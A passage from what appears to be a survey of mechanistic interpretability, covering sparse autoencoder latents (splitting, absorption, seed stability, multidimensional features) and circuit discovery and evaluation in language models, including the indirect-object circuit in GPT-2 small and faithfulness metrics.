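| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

No type of SAE is best on every measure. The L1 penalty gives the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. Letting a TopK SAE use more latents improves its reconstruction but makes its latents less stable.

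### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a property that has one latent in a small dictionary may have several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B, which had one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L".

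To detect splits, they picked the few latents that best predicted a token's first letter and trained a simple classifier on them. They checked whether adding one more latent improved the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test and counts an improvement of more than 0.03 as a split. Splitting does little harm here, because both narrower latents are easy to find.

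Absorption is more serious because it leaves gaps in a latent that seems to have a clear meaning. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most tokens starting with "s" (F1 score 0.81) but not on "short". A second latent, active on variants of "short", carried the missing information. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar as the main latent's to the "starts with S" direction found by a linear classifier, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about the same amount along that direction. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. The effect largely vanished when they first removed the part of its direction along "starts with S".

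This happens because of the sparsity term. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation vector on the word "short" is their sum. An SAE with a separate latent for each property needs both latents, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" latent points along the sum instead, it can reconstruct the vector by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second incurs a smaller penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their activations.

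Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and an SAE with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the narrower feature absorbed the broader one. Absorption can therefore occur even when the dictionary is the right size. They found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and adjusting the size or sparsity reduced it but didn't remove it. A latent that seems to detect deception could likewise fail to activate on some deceptive text, and a list of its strongest activations would not reveal those failures.

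### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. When they added latents from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent one, those without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. Latents with a counterpart tended to make it worse because they duplicated information, so the researchers used them to replace their counterparts instead.

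The larger SAE had 657 latents without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". On tokens where that latent was active, reconstruction error was higher than on other tokens by 0.589 for the smaller SAE and 0.293 for the larger one. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

Larger SAEs can also combine properties that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, would use two active latents to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, would use only one. The sparsity term therefore favours the larger SAE, although it adds no information.

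To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described 49,152 directions, using about four latents for each. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

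These results are strong evidence that the directions in larger dictionaries are not atomic. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its lists of parts are incomplete. A direction can also be close to a sum of others without the model building it from them. Showing that the model builds it that way would require intervening on the parts.

### Latents from different random seeds

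If SAEs found a unique set of units, changing the random starting weights should not change the result. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this with pairs of SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched latents one-to-one between the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

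By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. For smaller SAEs on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the share was 42%. When nine SAEs were trained on that model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched latents had accurate descriptions, including one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

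Gerasimov and colleagues found more overlap among 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This average is also the expected share of latents that two of their SAEs have in common, so it can be compared with the 30% figure.

A likely reason the two papers' results differ is that Paulo and Belrose required both encoder and decoder directions to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. One-to-one pairing does not explain the gap, because both papers found almost the same result whether each latent had to have its own counterpart or could share one.

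The studies also used different models and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, which would help explain their low figure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effect of dictionary size varies. When they increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

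For Pythia-160M, both papers also report results with 32,768 latents. Gerasimov and colleagues classified 56.9% of latents in layer 7 as stable, which puts the average reappearance at 54% or more, compared with 42% for Paulo and Belrose. Model size and dictionary size therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Training time does not explain it either. Paulo and Belrose trained these SAEs on 8 billion tokens and Gerasimov and colleagues on 1 billion, which should have raised Paulo and Belrose's figure, because both papers found that longer training makes latents more reproducible. The two groups also took activations from different places, the residual stream and the output of an MLP. This difference may account for part of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose found that MLP latents overlapped more than residual stream latents in GPT-2 but not in Pythia. These results do not show how much of the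 gap comes from the matching rule.

Latents that fail to reappear, called unstable here, seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for unstable latents being active less often, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automated descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

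Latents that appear in only some SAE training runs can still reflect real structure. If many features lie in the same plane, an SAE can cover the plane with a few directions, and many choices of directions work about equally well. Each run may pick different ones, although the plane stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The latents for the other 80 features reappeared almost every time, while those for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

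The GPT-2 SAEs showed a similar pattern. The main directions of one run's unstable latents fitted another run's unstable latents almost as well as the other run's own main directions did. A subspace can therefore be reproducible even when the individual latents inside it are not. But this subspace is large, with an effective dimension by their measure of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable latents. The subspace in the artificial example was only a plane. They acknowledge that this mechanism may not account for every unstable latent.

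### A control with random transformers

A latent may have a convincing description even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored automated descriptions of the latents, much as researchers do for neurons.

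In many settings, descriptions of latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially at larger sizes. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In a further control, every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, so the token no longer had a consistent vector, and the descriptions scored close to chance.

One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input token. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, even though training played no part in it. To test this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in random models but grew in the later layers of trained ones, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. They stress that SAEs may still find learned features in trained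 models, but that this can't be seen from the average description scores.

Checking whether latents reappear across training runs separates the two cases better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, description scores could still be high, but a much smaller share of latents reappeared. Latents that reappear can still be faulty, because absorption lowers the loss in every run and could leave the same gaps each time.

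### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may need several directions. Engels and colleagues define a multidimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, so a two-dimensional feature for location would reduce to two simpler ones. A feature for dog breeds would also reduce, because a dog has only one breed and the parts for different breeds would never be active together. A circle does not reduce, because each coordinate limits the values the other can take.

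An SAE tends to cover a circle with many latents that point to different places around it, so no single latent shows the shape. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions and examined each group's combined reconstruction. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in calendar order.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tested whether models use their circular representations of weekdays by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set all other directions in the activation to their averages. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. For this task, the plane containing the circle is therefore a better unit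 than any one direction in it. However, finding a circle doesn't prove that a model calculates with it, since GPT-2 also has one for weekdays but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly.

What the circle represents is less certain. Engels and colleagues saw that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as evidence that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) disagree in *Spokes, not a Ring*, based on experiments mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, later layers and the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. An irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much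 as clock times did. Moving the activation along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure.

This affects which observable to choose. Both papers study the same plane, but the variable's value could be an angle or one of seven days, and the newer evidence favours seven days. That evidence also weakens the statistical case for calling the feature irreducible, because Engels and colleagues had noted that a continuous circle would score better than separate clusters on one of their two measures. The finding that models use the plane to calculate with weekdays still stands.

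### Products of roles and fillers

A sum of features has no order. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same representation. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that language models solve it by combining each word, the filler, with its position in the structure, the role. They approximate the model's representation as

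$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a filler vector and $r_i$ is the vector for its role. The tensor product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $f_i$ by every entry of $r_i$, which gives a matrix. The weights $W$ and $b$ turn the sum of these matrices into an activation vector.

In a small example, "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), while the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If rows stand for fillers and columns for roles, and the verb is left out, the two sentences become

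$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding only the word vectors would give (1, 1) for both.

McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to a network's representations, then replaced those representations with the formula's output. They report that the network's behaviour changed little, if at all, and that they found this kind of structure in seven language models. When they edited a representation directly to move "clever" from the subject's role to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The role and filler vectors are therefore causally effective units, at least on the tasks tested.

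McCoy and colleagues found that the formula also worked for new pairs. It predicted the right representation for "scientist" as a subject even when the word never appeared in that role in the fitting data. A list of unrelated directions, one for each pair such as "cats as subject", could not do this. They also object that a model with a separate direction for each pair would need an enormous number of directions.

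If they are right, an SAE with one latent for each role-filler pair would list the products but miss the two sets of vectors that generate them. Their method is also limited, because the researcher must first propose the roles and fillers. A good fit shows that the proposed structure accounts for the behaviour, but another structure might too.

### Choosing a dictionary size

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard latents as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses. A single "starts with L" latent may be enough for a study of spelling, while a study of capitalisation needs the narrower pair that separates capital from lowercase. Dictionary size is therefore part of the choice of level, so a result about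 latents should state it, along with the SAE's type and sparsity.

Under this view, some dictionaries are still better than others. Many latents reappear across seeds, and these carry most of the information that the model's predictions depend on. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several SAEs, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable latents. Researchers who can train several SAEs can therefore reduce the influence of the seed, but they still have to choose the dictionary's size.

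Choosing a dictionary by task does not ensure that it is complete. Part of the original appeal of SAEs was that a complete dictionary of a model's features might let someone verify that the model will never lie. But Leask and colleagues, using stitching, found information missing from the smaller SAEs they tested. A dictionary that works well for detecting known kinds of lies could still lack a latent for another kind.

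## Circuits: nodes, edges and the tests they must pass

To explain a behaviour, a researcher has to show how several parts of a network produce it together. In mechanistic interpretability, such an explanation usually takes the form of a circuit. Both the meaning of "circuit" and the evidence required to identify one have changed since 2020.

### From connected features to subgraphs

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features are the basic units of a neural network and that features connected by weights form circuits. In an image network, for example, a feature that responds to curves may connect to later features that respond to more complex shapes. The weights define a circuit in this sense, so a researcher can describe it without choosing a task.

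Researchers studying language models adopted a definition based on the computational graph. Its nodes are quantities the network computes, such as the outputs of attention heads, and its edges show which nodes use the results of others. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They call this coarser than the 2020 definition because their nodes are model components instead of features. Some texts use both definitions. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe circuits as features linked by weights, then formally define them as subgraphs whose nodes are neurons. These two definitions are equivalent only if each feature has its own neuron.

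In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph $C = (V, E)$ of the computational graph underlying a model's behaviour on a specific task or dataset. The nodes $V$ are units such as neurons or SAE latents. Each edge in $E$ has a direction and a strength, which represents how much one node influences another. This influence depends on the input even though the weights are fixed, because a neuron with activation 0 passes nothing on, however large its weights are. The nodes and edges of a circuit can therefore differ from one input to the next.

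To define a circuit of this kind, researchers must choose a behaviour, a set of inputs, a metric and a type of node. Published circuits have used whole layers, attention heads, neurons, subspaces and SAE latents as nodes, and some split each head into its query, key and value inputs.

Researchers must also choose whether to count the same unit at two token positions as one node or two. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, or 18%. If each head counts as a separate node at each token position, the circuit contains only 1.1% of the nodes. Claims about how sparse circuits are are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same definition of a node.

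A circuit's edges depend on how the researcher represents the network as a graph. Since the residual stream is a sum, the graph can have a separate edge from each component to every later one. Ablating a node then changes the input to all later components, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes an even finer graph that separates every path from input to output, which is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, and a path can pass through or skip each one, so there are almost 17 million paths even if each layer counts as a single node.

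### Finding a circuit

Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. She begins with contrast pairs, such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". Her metric $m$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The two inputs in a pair differ only in grammatical number, so parts that process other properties should have similar activations on both.

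Next she scores each node. Activation patching measures a node's effect on $m$ directly but takes a separate run for every node, which is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gradient attribution estimates all these effects together. The gradient $\partial m / \partial v$ is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation $v$ changes, and one backward pass through the network gives this rate for every node. The estimated effect is

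$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is its counterpart.

The estimate is exact if $m$ changes at a constant rate between the two activations, but it can be far off otherwise. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have an activation of 4 on the original input and 0 on the counterpart. If $m$ rises by 1 for each unit of activation up to 2.2 and then stays flat, patching the neuron changes $m$ by 2.2. But the gradient at an activation of 4 is 0, so the estimate is 0.

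Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations. With ten steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 4. The gradient is 1 at the first five points and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. More steps bring the estimate closer to 2.2, but each step needs another backward pass.

A newer method called RelP needs only one. It fixes parts of the network's nonlinear operations at their values on the current input. In the example, the neuron's effect is 2.2 for an activation of 4, a ratio of 0.55. Multiplying this fixed ratio by 4 gives the exact effect. RelP treats a common activation function in this way, and also fixes the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step. The researcher uses these simplifications only for scoring, and evaluates the circuit in the original model.

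Modern MLPs need one more correction because each hidden neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the MLP's input. If these are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Increasing the input by 1% increases both quantities by 1% and the product by about 2%, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives 12, twice the correct amount. RelP halves the gradient at this multiplication. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this rule, the contributions assigned to a layer's inputs add up to its output.

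Once every node has a score, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones. She can repeat the evaluation with 10, 100 or 1,000 nodes to see how performance depends on the circuit's size, and can score and select edges in a similar way. Other search methods have no separate ranking step. ACDC works backwards from the output and ablates each edge in turn. Another method uses gradient descent to learn which nodes to ablate, removing as many as possible while changing the model's predictions as little as possible.

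Finally, she tests the circuit on sentence pairs that she did not use to find it. Otherwise, the circuit could do well only because its nodes happen to suit the sentences in the search set.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual test keeps the circuit running and ablates everything else. Arora and colleagues use

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

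Here $m(M)$ is the average metric for the full model, and $m(C)$ is the average when only the circuit runs normally. $m(\bar{C})$ is the average with the circuit ablated and the rest running, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average with every node ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, −0.2 with everything ablated, 2.6 for the circuit alone and 0.3 for the rest of the network alone. Faithfulness is (2.6 + 0.2)/(3.0 + 0.2) = 0.875, and completeness is (0.3 + 0.2)/(3.0 + 0.2) = 0.16. Subtracting the baseline matters more when ablating everything leaves much of the behaviour intact. If the baseline were 2.0 instead of −0.2, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.6.

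Completeness adds information that faithfulness does not provide because networks are not additive. If each node added a fixed amount to the metric, the two scores would always sum to 1. Suppose instead that a model has two identical subcircuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst value, because the other subcircuit still produces the behaviour when the first is removed.

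Wang and colleagues define completeness more strictly. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, ablating $K$ should leave the circuit and the full model performing similarly, so they want

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference. If $K$ is empty, this is the gap between the circuit and the full model. If $K$ is the whole circuit, it is the numerator of the completeness score above, apart from its sign. The simpler score therefore checks only one of the subsets that the stricter criterion covers.

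Ablating other subsets of the circuit can reveal missing components that the simpler score doesn't detect. Suppose a circuit contains components A and D but omits B, which can replace A but needs D's output. Ablating the whole circuit also disables B, so the simpler completeness score is perfect. If only A is ablated, B takes over in the full model, but the circuit on its own fails because it lacks B.

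The full network is perfectly faithful and complete, so these two tests alone would never favour a small circuit. Minimality is meant to exclude unnecessary parts. For each node $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other nodes in the circuit such that, once $K$ has been ablated, ablating $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is necessary because ablating one of two interchangeable nodes has no effect unless the other is ablated too. Passing this test shows that every node can matter, but not that the circuit is the smallest possible or the only one that would pass.

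### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard case for these tests is a circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave a higher logit to the correct name than to the repeated one on 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the logit difference averaged 3.56 across all of them. They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

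They worked backwards from the output using path patching. For each head, they replaced its activation with one from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along direct paths to a chosen target, such as the logits. All other heads kept receiving the original activation. This showed which heads affected the logits directly, and those heads became the target for the next search. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

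| Class | Number of heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token, induction and duplicate token heads (three classes) | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before and record where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

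Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names in general by computing what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose logits rose most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads send the name movers information about which name to avoid or which position to avoid. Both signals have an effect, but position matters more. Changing the position signal from the induction and duplicate token heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. In this circuit, the induction heads supply a position instead of predicting a repeated token.

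Unexpectedly, ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over their function. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing components, but they did not test this.

The circuit passed some of the tests. Alone, it reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, and in the minimality test each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original. The completeness scores were good when Wang and colleagues ablated random subsets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the worst subset, they found one whose ablation left the circuit and the full model differing by 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference. Most of the subsets this search found mixed heads from several classes, and they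 could not interpret them.

A simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be the better explanation. Ablating whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, though the search for the worst subset gave similarly poor scores for both circuits.

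The account also has gaps that these scores do not measure. The 26 heads cannot do the task by themselves. Wang and colleagues left all MLPs running, and ablating every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. The circuit covers only a narrow set of sentences from 15 templates. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" did not have this effect. When "Mary" was repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover. The circuit helped the researchers devise this test, though they acknowledge that someone could have thought of it without the circuit.

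### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Wang and colleagues had specified it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. When ablation was limited to the token positions the circuit leaves out, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's logit difference was larger than the full model's. Miller and colleagues find this result concerning because this test best matches the original hypothesis. Ablating the remaining components at every token position lowered the scores. Inserting activations from individual sentences instead of averages also lowered them, though for edges this second difference was not statistically significant.

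The order of averaging also affected the circuit's score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Averaging the percentages for individual sentences gives a higher score. In an invented example, the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.25, or 89%. The individual ratios are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

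Faithfulness also varied widely between sentences. Some scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A good average can therefore hide sentences on which the circuit's logit difference is far larger than the full model's and others on which it is far smaller. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case too.

Some of this variation arises because the tests address different questions. They show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position, it computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The one attention head it uses receives position information directly from the input. Replacing this information with that from another text of the same length changes nothing, because the two are identical, but replacing it with zero breaks the computation.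 Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

An earlier comparison of three search methods mixed two kinds of ablation. The methods used replacement values from other inputs, but the researchers judged them against a circuit defined by zero ablation, so the methods seemed to miss correct edges. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

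For the indirect-object task, mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the reference sentences, including the information that the next word should be a name. It therefore finds the circuit for choosing between names, while zero ablation would also include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all. Neither method is wrong, but a faithfulness score has no clear meaning unless the researcher states which ablation she used. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

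### Circuits made of neurons

In recent circuit research, many researchers used SAE latents as nodes because they thought circuits made of neurons would be too large. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers, each with 14,336 hidden neurons. They used four kinds of subject-verb agreement:

| Type | Original input | Correct verb | Changed input | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
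| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each type, they used 300 pairs to find circuits and another 40 to test them. They measured the logit difference between the two verb forms and replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. They counted a unit separately at each token position.

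One study compared several choices of node, including the MLPs' hidden activations, single entries of the MLPs' output vectors, and SAE latents. Earlier comparisons used the output entries to represent neurons, although the output vectors have no privileged basis. With integrated gradients, circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries at similar scores. SAE circuits were somewhat smaller than the hidden-neuron circuits.

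Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE circuits. Only the method for estimating which neurons mattered had changed, so the neurons' remaining disadvantage had come from poor estimates. Researchers should therefore check that they are recording the right quantities and selecting the right units before they reject a level because its descriptions are too large. A better method might improve the SAEs too, but RelP helped those trained on MLP outputs only slightly and those trained on the residual stream not at all.

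Hidden neurons also ranked above output entries in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in Llama when the search used single sentences instead of contrast pairs and compared each activation with zero. RelP also found better neuron circuits than integrated gradients in these experiments. Its advantage is less clear for coarser nodes. On a benchmark whose nodes are whole heads and MLPs, the average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes was 0.08 for RelP, 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.08 for plain gradients.

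The selected neurons fit the task to some extent. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the neurons selected at the subject ("secretaries") and the preposition ("near") were generally in middle layers and represented whether the noun was plural. The neurons selected at "cars", just before the verb, were mostly in late layers and represented the form of the verb. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages.

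Automated descriptions often miss a neuron's role in a circuit. The highest-scoring neuron at the subject has a label about the Portuguese word "podem", a plural form of "can". Arora and colleagues looked at the texts that activate it most strongly in each direction and found that strongly negative activations mark plural subjects in English. A researcher who relied on the label would probably consider the neuron irrelevant to the task.

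Edges are harder to reduce. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which had up to 500,000 possible connections. Keeping about 100,000 of these gave a faithfulness of just over 80%. That graph is sparse by computational standards, but it is too large for anyone to read as an explanation. They acknowledge that even the sets of neurons are too large to interpret easily and that researchers need ways to group them. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can use neurons to identify a small, causally effective part of the model, at least for agreement, but not that the resulting circuit is easy to understand.

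### Attribution graphs

Another approach replaces the MLPs with components that are easier to interpret before tracing the circuit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If several MLPs in a row add to the same feature, one latent can represent what would otherwise be a chain of similar latents.

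An attribution graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt. To build one, researchers run the original model, record its attention weights and normalisation divisors, and hold these fixed. Wherever a transcoder's output differs from that of the MLP it replaces, they add an error node that supplies the difference. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The effects of one latent on another are linear, so the total input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, plus a constant. The graph's edges show these contributions.

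In a hypothetical graph, a latent that promotes plural verbs receives a total input of 4.0, with 2.5 from a latent for plural nouns, 0.9 from the embedding of a word and 0.6 from error nodes. The graph leaves the 15% from error nodes unexplained, because these nodes have no incoming edges that a researcher could trace further back. Error nodes also guarantee that the graph matches the original output exactly, however poor the transcoder is, so the match does not show that the explanation is complete.

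When the attention weights are fixed, an attribution graph also can't show why a head attended to a position, only what it carried from there. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads affect the output by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention would show the name movers copying "Mary" but would omit the step that made them attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

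Researchers also have to test whether the graph describes the original model. If a group of latents in the graph appears to represent plural subjects, they can suppress that group in the original model and check whether the model switches to a singular verb. Arora and colleagues made similar graphs from neurons and found groups with comparable roles, including in questions about state capitals. Neurons are part of the original MLPs, so these graphs need no error nodes for reconstruction. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not report results for the same gradient method with neurons instead of transcoder latents. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the transcoder contributes.

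### Models trained with sparse weights

Researchers can also make circuits simpler by training models in which most weights are zero. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small transformers. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do a given task while the other nodes were fixed at their average activations.

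One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit contains one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. A reader can trace these steps through individual weights, which is a return to the 2020 definition of a circuit.

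Gao and colleagues found that, for a model of a given size, sparser weights made circuits easier to interpret but predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. The results show that a transformer can learn readable circuits when training forces its weights to be sparse, but they don't show that ordinary models contain similar circuits. Gao and colleagues also reported early attempts to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

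Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary architectures may be becoming sparser for other reasons. In mixture-of-experts models, for example, each token passes through only a few of many separate MLPs. This limits how many neurons are active on a token but not how many connections each neuron has, so it could reduce the number of nodes in a circuit without making the edges between them any sparser.

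## Whether a circuit is unique, and what stays the same across models

Two researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour, and both circuits can pass the tests for faithfulness and completeness. One circuit may be wrong, or each may contain only some of the parts the network could use. Counting the circuits that pass would require checking every possible circuit, which is feasible only in very small networks.

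### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow the term identifiability from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation must consist of an algorithm, here a combination of logic gates, and the location of each gate in the network.

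Researchers look for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first strategy, they find a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. In the algorithm-first strategy, they propose an algorithm and then search for neurons that behave like its variables.

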